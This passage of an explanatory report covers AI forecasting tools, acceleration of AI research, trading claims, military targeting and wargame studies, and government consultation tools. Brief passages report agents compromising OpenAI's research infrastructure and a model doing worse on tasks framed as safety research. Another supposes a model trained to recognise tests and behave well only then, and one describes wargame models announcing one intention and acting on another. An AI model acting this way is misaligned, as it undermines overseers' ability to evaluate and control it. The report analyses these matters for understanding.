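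For comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs about language models, with five people judging each pair for about nine minutes. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the forecaster was right on 29 (64.4%). Choosing the best researcher on each topic afterwards would have raised the human total only to 27. With so few pairs, two equally good forecasters whose errors were unrelated would differ by seven or more about one time in seven. Most researchers also think about an idea for much longer than nine minutes before spending weeks on it. Still, the experts did no better than a coin flip, which suggests that a better forecaster could save a lot of effort.

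The most realistic test used unpublished ideas, half from an AI system and half from researchers. Specialists had tested each idea against an existing method. The forecaster was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of skill. The accuracy was also well below 77%.

Some of the forecaster's accuracy may come from surface features. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose hundreds of such features, such as whether an idea was more complex or more specialised. The forecaster was right 81% of the time on average when a feature pointed to the winner and 69% when it pointed to the loser. The forecaster also gives no reasons for a researcher who disagrees to examine, because training it to reason before answering left it no better than chance.

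*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models, which need little computing power, matched or beat frontier models at comparing research ideas after training. The paper covers only research on language and does not establish how much such a model would help someone choose what to work on.

The best-known result outside AI comes from neuroscience, where language models outperformed human experts at telling real abstracts from copies with altered findings. Wen and colleagues consider this a much easier task, since even a small model gets more than 80% right after training. A model may be able to spot the altered abstract because it is internally inconsistent, whereas someone planning an experiment has no findings to read.

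These results bear on Finnveden's hope that AI could improve at understanding the world without improving equally at building technology. General models that were poor at predicting experiments became fairly good at it after training on a few thousand past results, so skill at forecasting elections does not seem to bring skill at predicting experiments. But the training method carries over from one task to the other. Wen and colleagues drew on work on forecasting world events, which combined document search with training on questions that already had answers. Anyone who publishes a better way to train models to forecast wars and treaties may also be giving AI developers a better way to choose experiments. Developers could probably use it to greater effect than academics, because they have records of their own failed experiments, while conference papers mostly report successes.

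### How many experiments a forecaster saves

Suppose one idea in five works. A forecaster judges each idea correctly with probability a, whether the idea is good or bad, and researchers test only the ideas it approves. For each good idea there are four bad ones, so it approves 4(1 − a) bad ideas for every a good ones. The number of tests per success is therefore

1 + 4(1 − a)/a.

The table shows this formula's results for the two accuracies that Wen and colleagues measured, if each test takes 103.4 hours, as in the study of unpublished ideas.

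| Forecaster | Tests per success | Hours of testing per success | Ideas needed per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 517 | 5 |
| Right 63.6% of the time | 3.3 | 340 | 7.9 |
| Right 77% of the time | 2.2 | 227 | 6.5 |

Even the weaker forecaster saves about a third of the work. The imaginary company's tool, which cut trials per success from five to two and a half, would have to be right about 73% of the time, which is between the two measured accuracies.

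The last column shows the drawback of using a forecaster, which also rejects some ideas that would have worked, so researchers have to come up with more ideas. This matters little if an AI system can produce hundreds of ideas, but a great deal if good ideas are rare. Accuracy alone can also be misleading. If only one idea in five works, a forecaster that rejected every idea would be right 80% of the time but would never find one that works.

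The saving also depends on how people use the forecaster. If it only chooses between two new ideas at a time, which is closer to the task it learned, developers need about 4.1 tests per success at the lower accuracy and 3.5 at the higher. Developers can also try ideas in small, cheap runs before paying for large ones. A forecaster is then useful only for what it adds to the small run's results, and nobody outside the companies seems to have measured this contribution.

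A developer that saved computing power in this way would probably use it for more experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) gives some evidence that freed computing power is readily put to other uses. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its most capable models, and in the following week those models used 59% less computing power in one kind of training. Increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

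### How much faster frontier developers are working

The wider measurements from late 2026 cover every kind of AI assistance, including writing code, running experiments and finding faults. They show how much AI as a whole speeds up AI research. None of them isolates the effect of forecasting, which could account for only part of that speedup.

OpenAI reported in September that its research staff used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher had reached a record, although the company also had much more computing power. A follow-up report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that agents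 failed three-quarters of the difficult coding tasks in inference, the process by which a finished model answers users.

These figures describe activity, which can grow much faster than progress. If agents make writing code ten times faster but a training run still takes a week, each experiment that needs one will still take at least a week. OpenAI acknowledges this and expects its researchers to spend more and more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

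METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated how fast Anthropic's Claude models were improving. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They measured progress with an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times what it was.

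The estimate is sensitive to METR's method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analyses of the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Readers cannot settle the matter themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR saw the missing evidence and still reached its conclusion, so some real acceleration seems likely, but its size is much less certain.

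Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes, and an internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The following month, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

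Both statements could be true if AI has sped up many steps of the research without yet speeding up the whole process, or if the effect appeared only after the report's data ended. A company also has reasons to emphasize different things in a safety report and in an interview about its products. The report is better evidence because it gives figures.

Public contests do not show a speed-up either. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, examined speed records for training small AI systems, including some records that people had set with the help of language models. The records improved no faster than before, although discoveries of software flaws and new mathematics had clearly accelerated. The note calls this something of a puzzle. One possible explanation is that the companies' gains depend on computing power and internal tools that contestants lack.

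### What forecasting could add

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. In her simple model, the rate at which researchers find better methods is proportional to √(L × E), where L is labour and E is computing power for experiments. If E stays the same, doubling the rate takes four times the labour. After allowing for other factors, such as ideas becoming harder to find, she guesses that Anthropic's researchers may be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

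A forecaster would help differently, because it saves both labour and computing power. Cutting the tests per success from 5 to 3.3 makes both about 1.5 times as productive, so in Cotra's model the rate of discovery also rises by a factor of about 1.5. An assistant that made only labour 1.5 times as productive would raise the rate by a factor of √1.5, or about 1.2. If computing power for experiments is what limits researchers, choosing experiments well helps more than writing their code quickly.

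How much the shortage holds them back is disputed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that METR's result rules out the strongest claims about the shortage, since progress has already doubled mostly through extra labour, but that the shortage could still slow progress later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of such bottlenecks, so outsiders have little evidence for judging them.

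Predicting research results has probably contributed little to the speed-up so far. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share, and people still judged which ideas to pursue. Planning takes fewer words than programming, so the share understates its importance, but agents generally seem to carry out experiments that people have chosen. If so, the speed-up that a good forecaster could bring would mostly add to what METR measured.

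### Whether safety research gains as much

Some safety research is as easy to check as any other AI research. A team can find out in a day whether a new filter blocks a collection of known jailbreaks, or whether a monitoring system catches sabotage the team has planted. Wen and colleagues gave their experts pairs on five topics, one of which was alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A forecaster trained on past results should help people choose between filters about as well as it helps them choose between training methods, but it would also help people choose between jailbreaks.

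Other safety questions have no quick test, such as whether a model that behaves well during tests will also behave well when nothing indicates that it is being watched. Past results can mislead a forecaster about this. Suppose one training method makes a model more honest, while another trains it to recognise tests and behave well during them. The second method could score higher, so a forecaster trained on past scores would rank it first, and the experiment would appear to confirm that ranking.

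METR's estimate concerns progress on well-specified tasks, which is also where AI helps researchers most. Suppose capabilities advance 1.9 times as fast, and half of a company's safety research speeds up equally while the other half, on questions that are hard to check, does not speed up. When the company reaches any level of capability, it will have done (0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5)/1.9, or about 76%, of the safety research it would otherwise have done by that level. The whole shortfall is in the hard-to-check questions, and the company would have to put 1.9 times the effort into them to make it up.

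OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety, but says "we cannot assume" that safety will keep pace. Its chief scientist has said that no laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. AI may also be less helpful for safety research than for capabilities research. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models did worse work on tasks framed as safety research than on matching tasks framed as capabilities research.

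Developers can shift effort towards safety. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July 2026, the company paused some training for two weeks. Between 20 July and 6 August, it used most of the computing power in one class of experiments on its newest models to test safety and security improvements. This emergency response shows little about the usual balance between capabilities and safety work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between the two, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached any conclusion.

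## Use by traders, companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies

Frontier developers want better predictions, but so do hedge funds, large companies and armed forces, where the start-ups behind several leading AI forecasters are looking for customers. The trading firm DRW was among the investors when Mantic raised $4 million in 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025). Cassi raised £500,000 in December 2025. Mishcon de Reya (2025), the law firm that advised Cassi, describes its product as being for "boards and commanders" in government, finance and critical infrastructure.

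Preseen is running trials with some of the world's largest hedge funds, an asset manager and a financial data company, according to *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (2026) by Agarwal, an investor in the company. Customers ask a question with a deadline, get a probability about fifteen minutes later, and receive updates as events unfold. The system draws on satellite images, procurement records, diplomatic flights and enrolments at international schools. Agarwal says it detected unusual Russian flight activity in December 2025 before anyone had written about it. This is an anecdote from an investor, but it suggests that customers are paying for early information as well as better judgement.

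### Claims of trading profits

Before Preseen was a company, its co-founder Theo Summer turned $35 into about $1.9 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, according to Agarwal. (The blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* rounds this to $2 million.) That would require multiplying his money nearly fivefold every month on average. When the blogger asked whether he could do it again, Summer said no, because the easy money on Kalshi was limited, his AI had already taken it, and people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him.

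His answer makes sense because a trader's own purchases move the price. If a contract costs 40 cents and a forecaster thinks it is worth 60, buying it is profitable only until the price reaches 60. In a small market, that may take a few thousand dollars. Someone who started with a billion dollars could not have made much more from the same pricing errors.

FutureSearch told the same blog that it was beating the stock market by 25%. The company's own account, *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, describes a paper portfolio of hypothetical trades. In August 2025, FutureSearch's AI forecast the earnings of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Such an analysis costs the company at least $10,000. The portfolio combined bets on the shares that looked most undervalued with bets against those that looked most overvalued. By May 2026, its annualised alpha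 (the return that general market movements do not explain) was 21%, and its Sharpe ratio (the excess return divided by its volatility) was 3.1.

A rough test of whether luck could explain a portfolio's returns is to multiply its annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of the number of years. Here that is 3.1 × √0.75, or about 2.7. Luck would produce a result at least this high less than 1% of the time if nobody had tried any other portfolio. But companies have little reason to publicise portfolios that lose money, and paper portfolios do not show how real purchases would have moved prices. FutureSearch has also published a Kalshi portfolio, and its *From Forecasts to a Portfolio* makes clear that this was a simulation too.

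General models that traded real money without special preparation did badly. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its holdings and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web, keep notes and put up to 15% of its account into any one market. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of their starting money, and those that did more research did no better. On Polymarket, where they could choose from every market instead of a fixed list, they lost only 1.1% on average, though they traded there for about half as long.

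One version of xAI's Grok was right about 71.4% of the Polymarket contracts it held until they resolved. A trader with that record can still lose money. If each contract costs 80 cents and pays $1 when the trader is right, the average loss is 8.6 cents per contract. To profit, a trader has to be right more often than the price implies, which is harder than being right most of the time.

The best-documented use of these tools with real money is at the hedge fund firm Bridgewater Associates. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs* reports that its AI systems manage billions of dollars profitably, but warns that their output "will inevitably contain a degree of inaccuracy and error". Its AI fund had gross assets of $3.3 billion in March 2026, according to regulatory data reproduced in HedgeFundsList's *Bridgewater Aia Labs Macro Trading Company, LP*. The fund gained 11% in 2025, according to Institutional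 Investor, whose source had seen the results. Bridgewater's flagship fund, in which people have a larger role, gained 34%.

| Result | Real money? | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| $35 became about $1.9 million on Kalshi | Yes | Preseen's founder and investor |
| 21% annualised alpha on American shares | No | FutureSearch |
| Six general models lost 16% to 31% on Kalshi | Yes | The researchers who ran the accounts |
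| Bridgewater's AI fund gained 11% in 2025 | Yes | A person who had seen the results |

Only the Bridgewater fund is known to have an annual audit. An audit can confirm what a fund is worth, but not how much of its profit came from AI.

A forecaster can be useful to a fund even if it is less accurate than the market. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a system built by Bridgewater researchers on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. The system's forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market's prices, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the prices alone. For example, if the market's forecasts have a mean squared error of 1, the AI's have 2, and the errors are unrelated, then giving the market two-thirds of the weight and the AI one-third reduces the error to (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 2 = 2/3.

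Forecasting skill may explain only a small part of what AI earns in markets. In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, said that most AIs making money on Polymarket did so by quoting prices to buyers and sellers and keeping the difference, exploiting gaps between prices, or reacting to news before others did, rather than by trying to predict the future better than anyone else. One hedge fund he spoke to had tried to judge within 300 seconds whether breaking news, such as a drone strike, would make the price of Bitcoin more volatile. Such a judgment is nearly pure foreknowledge in Hirshleifer's sense.

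Schwarz also said that hedge funds were so secretive that outsiders would probably never learn if one had found a reliable way to profit from forecasting. Public evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether Forethought is right to worry that the rich will buy ever better foresight. Summer's $35 suggests that small traders can get started. Free Systems' *Can AI Reason About Politics?* describes a political scientist who built his own trading agent, which made many mistakes but searched thousands of contracts he could never have read. In larger markets, firms that own data probably have the advantage. Bridgewater has fifty years of its own research to train on, and its AI fund's minimum investment is $10 million.

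### Company planning and investment in AI

Some forecasts are meant for planning as well as trading. By November 2026, Mantic had produced 100,000 conditional forecasts about the results of S&P 500 companies. A manufacturer could use forecasts like these to compare its likely sales with and without a new tariff, and an investor could use them to decide which shares to sell if the tariff passed.

Most of the 100,000 conditional forecasts may never be scored, because each can be checked only if its condition comes true. If each condition had a 10% chance, about 90,000 would go untested. The other 10,000 would not be independent tests, since one event, such as a new tariff, could settle hundreds of them at once.

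Better business forecasts could also affect how fast AI develops by changing how much people invest in it. In July 2026 Greg Jensen, who oversees Bridgewater's AI work, warned of slowing revenue growth in the AI industry and a looming shortage of capital. Schwarz believes FutureSearch was the first to work out correctly, in 2024, how much of OpenAI's revenue came from consumers, businesses and developers, when press reports had it badly wrong. If information like this stops investors from financing a data centre that would never pay for itself, it saves them money and may give safety researchers more time.

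More accurate forecasts could either increase or reduce investment in AI. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $30 billion if demand for AI keeps growing, but nothing otherwise. Investors should fund it if the chance of growth is above one in three. An accurate forecast that raises their estimate from 25% to 50% would lead them to build, while one that lowers it from 50% to 25% would lead them not to. Since forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress, correcting that mistake might increase investment, although technical progress does not always produce revenue. Investors' calculations in both cases leave out the harm that a more powerful model might do to people who never invested in it.

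### Maven and the speed of targeting

The armed forces' best-known AI system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, is mainly used to describe current conditions rather than to forecast. It combines data from many sensors on a digital map, identifies objects such as vehicles, and helps officers decide what to attack. It grew out of a 2017 project to help analysts review hours of drone video, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). Maven counts as an epistemic tool, but its users want the information so that they can carry out attacks.

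By March 2026, every American regional command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it stable funding, by the end of September. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) called the deadline ambitious. The Army's contract, worth $480 million in 2024, now has a ceiling of about $1.3 billion. NATO bought a version in March 2025. That September, Britain announced a partnership with Palantir on targeting and military decisions, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years (*Project Maven* gives both dates). No government is known to have spent a similar amount on AI tools for arms control.

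Maven seems to save a great deal of labour. Emelia Probasco, in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), found that an American army corps using it in exercises could match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Barrientos more recently reported, in *Pentagon Locks in Palantir’s AI as Core Military Infrastructure*, that Maven has more than 20,000 users and produces 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Those numbers are hard to check because much of the system's use is secret.

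If they are right, human review becomes difficult. Twenty people sharing 1,000 recommendations an hour would have 72 seconds for each one. Spending five minutes on each would take about 83 people working without a break. If 2% of the recommendations were wrong and reviewers caught 90% of those, two wrong targets an hour would still get through. Reviewers in a hurry would probably catch fewer errors.

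Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is old. In 2024 Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* reported that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are better evidence of the need to test in bad conditions than of how well today's system performs. Critics worry that Maven could suggest the wrong targets, including civilians. Palantir's UK chief, Louis Mosley, calls it "a support tool" and says that the armed forces are accountable for how they use it, according to TechBriefly (2026). That division of responsibility is reasonable only if officers have enough time and information to reject the software's suggestions.

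Another American system, Thunderforge, is closer to the strategic advice tools that Forethought describes. The Pentagon gave Scale AI the contract in March 2025, and the Indo-Pacific and European commands were to be the first users. Language models are supposed to help planners draft courses of action and test them in simulated wargames. The main attraction is again speed, since a staff can take months to draft a campaign plan. But a plan for a war that never happens is even harder to score than a conditional forecast, so planners may have to judge the software by how convincing its plans sound.

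### Language models in simulated crises

If officers consult language models in a crisis, it matters whether the models lean towards force. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a model play the leaders of eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. They tested five models this way. All five escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up their armed forces. A few simulations ended in nuclear attacks. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent.

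Those models are long out of date, but better ones have not behaved more peacefully. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Before each move, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's action. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever gave way to its opponent, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no time limit and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

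The models in Payne's games reasoned with some skill about deception and what their opponents believed, but this did not make them safer. Opponents responded to threats by escalating more often than by conceding, and crises escalated faster when both sides found each other's threats credible. A model can therefore predict its opponent well and still choose badly, and a tournament that scores only predictions would not measure those choices.

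Neither experiment shows what would happen if a human leader asked a model for advice. The models made the decisions themselves, nobody could die, and much of what the models had learned about nuclear crises came from fiction and strategic theory. Twenty-one games among three models are also better evidence about one game's rules than about AI in general. Human players can be reckless in wargames too, so a fair test needs to compare the models with people.

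In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and asked language models to simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed on particular actions and varied with the model and its instructions. When the models simulated the players' discussions, the simulated experts agreed with one another far too easily. A commander who used such a simulation to look for objections to a plan might miss some that real officers would raise.

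### Information that prevents wars

Better information could also prevent wars, because some begin when each side expects to win. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war destroys things both sides value, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. They can fail to reach one if they disagree about who would win.

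Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Country A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it expects 70 − 10 = 60 from a war and will not settle for less. Country B thinks A's chance is only 40%, so B expects 60 − 10 = 50. Their demands add up to 110, but there is only 100 to divide. If both believed an accurate forecast that A's chance was 55%, A would accept 45 and B would accept 35, leaving 20 to bargain over. Correcting one side's estimate would be enough in this example, since the demands would add up to 95. However, the better-informed side would have to concede more, so it might prefer to share the forecast.

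An accurate forecast can also lead to war. Suppose both sides learn that A's chance of winning, now 55%, will fall to 30% next year because B is rearming. A expects 45 from fighting now, but at most 40 from any settlement next year. Unless B can make a binding commitment not to reopen a deal made now, A has a reason to attack immediately. A forecasting tool alone would only make this problem clearer, but coordination tools such as confidential monitoring might help by letting B show that it had stopped rearming.

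An AI forecaster might not have calmed the missile race of the late 1950s, because the missing facts were Soviet secrets. A system that read public sources would have found Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missiles. Better intelligence about the missiles themselves finally corrected the American overestimate.

### Forecasts that intelligence agencies did not use

Intelligence agencies had accurate forecasts long before AI could supply them. In 2010 the American intelligence community opened a prediction market on its classified network, where thousands of officials could bet on world events without real money. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found the market more accurate than the agencies' own written analysis. In a reply, the psychologist David Mandel pointed out a weakness in the comparison. Intelligence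 reports often use words such as "likely", so other analysts had to guess which probabilities the writers meant.

Although the market was accurate, the agencies never made it a regular part of their reports, and it closed around 2020. For *Obstacles to harnessing analytic innovations in foreign policy analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about the reasons. The interviewees described bureaucratic rivalry, leaders with little interest in probabilities, and officials who did not know what the market could do. An analyst whose job is to explain a country to the president gains little from a probability produced by anonymous colleagues, particularly if it contradicts the analyst's own report.

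Britain started a similar platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. In its first year, about 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts on it, according to The Economist. These figures do not show whether a forecast changed any minister's decision, and the secrecy of the work makes that hard for outsiders to find out.

AI forecasters remove some of the practical obstacles, since a minister with a question would not have to wait for enough people to take an interest in it. An agency could also run an AI forecaster on a classified network, where it might combine secret reports with public sources. But the obstacles that Samotin and colleagues describe are mostly about people, and making forecasts easier to get does not make a leader more interested in probabilities. No public evidence yet shows that AI forecasts have changed an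 intelligence agency's conclusions, though an agency that relied on them probably wouldn't announce it.

Replacing the human platforms would also reduce how much people learn from forecasting. Harford argues that much of the value of forecasting and scenario planning comes from the process, which makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. An official who has spent a month forecasting whether a ceasefire will hold knows which signs to watch for when it starts to fail, but might need to ask again if an AI had supplied the same probability in five minutes.

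## Use by governments and the public in policy and fact-checking

Intelligence agencies could leave accurate forecasts unused because nobody had to act on them. Civilian departments often have a legal duty to consider the public's views, and AI has a more routine use there. British departments run about 500 public consultations a year, on subjects from water companies to cosmetic treatments. Officials or consultants sort the answers by theme, which can take months and cost up to £100,000 per consultation, according to *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

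### Sorting the public's answers

The UK government has built its own tool, called Consult, to analyse responses to public consultations. According to DSIT's *Consult*, a 2025 record from the science and technology department, a language model judges whether each response supports the proposal, drafts a list of themes from batches of responses, merges duplicates and rewords the themes neutrally. It then labels each response with the themes mentioned in it. For a proposal to restrict advertising of unhealthy food, the themes might include freedom of choice and making healthy food cheaper. Officials can change any of the output.

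Consult's largest known job was a review of the water industry in England and Wales, which received more than 50,000 responses. Consult sorted them in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The checking averaged about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have reread them all. In an earlier trial on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response. At that rate, checking 50,000 would take about 320 hours.

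The team behind Consult has tested its accuracy several times. In a 2024 test, two policy advisers and the AI each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and a senior adviser supplied the answer key. The AI matched the key on 62% of themes and the advisers on 70 to 73%. The two advisers matched each other only 62% of the time. Consult did better in the water review, where it had F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored only 0.74 against each other. An F1 score falls when a tool misses themes that reviewers found or adds themes that they did not.

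The government reported in its announcement that Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison is more flattering to Consult because it had two chances to agree. A tool that matched each group 59% of the time, independently, would match at least one of them 83% of the time (1 − 0.41² ≈ 0.83).

Some of the tests may also overstate the tool's accuracy because reviewers saw its answers first. The Scottish reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, which could mean that the themes were right or that busy reviewers just accepted them. The UK government used a similar method in part of its evaluation of a Department for Transport tool, which it concluded was accurate. According to Computer Weekly, that tool assigns a theme to a response only if most of several language models agree.

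High average accuracy is enough for counting themes, since Consult's errors hardly changed which themes ranked highest in Scotland. But a tool can get an excellent F1 score and still miss a rare answer, such as one engineer among 50,000 people explaining that a proposed rule would make a certain kind of dam unsafe. The water review's staff read the responses from companies and other organisations in detail themselves, but this protects against such a miss only if the engineer works for one of them.

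The government says Consult helped speed up its decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but does not say that the tool changed the decision. Scotland's public health minister, Jenni Minto, said in a UK government press release that Consult let officials move more quickly to the policy questions. The tool is still being tested on a few live consultations. Its team is not accepting new ones and plans a wider release in 2027. England's housing ministry has also supported a pilot on comments about local plans, which guide where building can happen (MHCLG, *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis*, 2026).

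### Deliberation online

Some governments want people to respond to one another, not just submit separate answers to a consultation. Taiwan has the longest record of doing this online. In 2015 its vTaiwan project used a program called Polis to discuss how to regulate the taxi company Uber. Polis asks people to vote on one another's short statements, groups them by how they voted, and highlights statements that every group supports. The government adopted several of the points the groups agreed on. In 2024, about 450 people discussed online fraud in small video groups, and within months a new law required large platforms to verify their advertisers. Scam advertisements were already a political problem, so it is hard to say how much the discussions contributed to the law.

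Language models make it easier to handle thousands of suggestions from the public. In early 2025, about 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, proposed and voted on ideas for the area's next 25 years. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used its models to sort and summarise them. In Japan, supporters of "broad listening" use AI to turn large numbers of comments into a map of opinion. The engineer Takahiro Anno did this when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024, and revised his manifesto in response. He lost, but won a seat in the national parliament a year later. Candidates can revise a manifesto quickly in response to public input, but officials have many chances to drop an idea from a 25-year plan.

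Engaged California is the best documented of the recent American programmes. It began in early 2025 with people affected by the Los Angeles wildfires, and more than 8,000 had signed up when the Santa Monica Daily Press published *Newsom calls on fire survivors to help shape rebuilding*. Participants first chose the issues that mattered most to them, then discussed those issues online. After six months they had an action plan that prioritised infrastructure, communications and financial support, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*. Government Technology reports that state staff use a dashboard to find policy ideas in the comments and to see which groups have not been heard from.

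Governor Gavin Newsom promised that officials would "lay the groundwork toward taking concrete actions", which commits them to very little. Weinberg (2025) judged the pilot responsive and constructive, with some things to improve, but he wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, whose California programme helped to run it, so his assessment is not independent. Showing that the plan changed a decision would require a list of its proposals, what the state did about each, and what it had already intended to do.

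### Whether consultation shares power

Critics of consultation have long argued that it can make a decision look legitimate without giving anyone a say in it. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) classed consultation as a form of tokenism when people have no assurance that officials will act on what they hear. AI could worsen this problem by making consultation cheap. A department that can process 50,000 comments for £240 can consult on many more decisions, publish a chart of the answers, and still do what it had already planned.

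Engaged California gives the critics some support. Its first topic was supposed to be social media rules for young people, but officials switched to the fires a few weeks before the launch, according to democracy.community. The fires were an urgent and reasonable choice, but the state made that choice, and it also decides what to do with the plan.

People who run these programmes reply that the realistic alternative is usually a slower consultation with fewer participants, not a transfer of power. DSIT expects cheaper analysis to let departments run more consultations and to make the public's views more likely to influence policy. California has released its raw data and code, so outsiders can check whether officials have summarised the comments fairly.

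That addresses the worry about distortion better than the worry about power. An accurate summary makes it more embarrassing for officials to ignore the public, but they can still do so. A stronger safeguard would be for officials to promise, before the consultation opens, to accept certain results or explain publicly why they won't. They can do this without AI, and better AI doesn't make them more willing to do it.

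### Public input into AI models

AI companies have tried similar methods on their own products. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They called the experiment Collective Constitutional AI. In ordinary constitutional AI, the developer writes the principles, the model criticises and revises its answers to fit them, and training then rewards the answers that fit best.

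The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. It emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more, and more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one small model on each list. The two models scored about the same on language and mathematics tests, and people found them equally helpful. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test of stereotypes about nine characteristics, such as age and disability.

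The experiment showed that ordinary people can supply principles a developer can train on without making the model less useful, but it did not give them control. Researchers merged similar statements and turned the rest into instructions, and Anthropic's main models continued to follow a constitution written by the company. In 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people from several countries with its rules for its models, and changed some of the rules where the two differed. OpenAI also decided which suggestions to accept. Neither project gave the public a say in how fast to build more capable models or when to release them, which matters more for catastrophic risk than a chatbot's manner.

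### AI-written notes on X

The public has more formal power in Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, because volunteers decide which notes appear. They write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note only if volunteers who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to write notes, but not rate them.

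X's algorithm finds this kind of agreement by estimating each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, then separating a note's general helpfulness from its appeal to one side. As a simplified example, suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. All the left-leaning raters and none of the right-leaning ones like the first note, while 70% of each side like the second. The first note has higher overall approval, 80% to 70%, but averaging the two sides' approval rates puts the second ahead, 70% to 50%.

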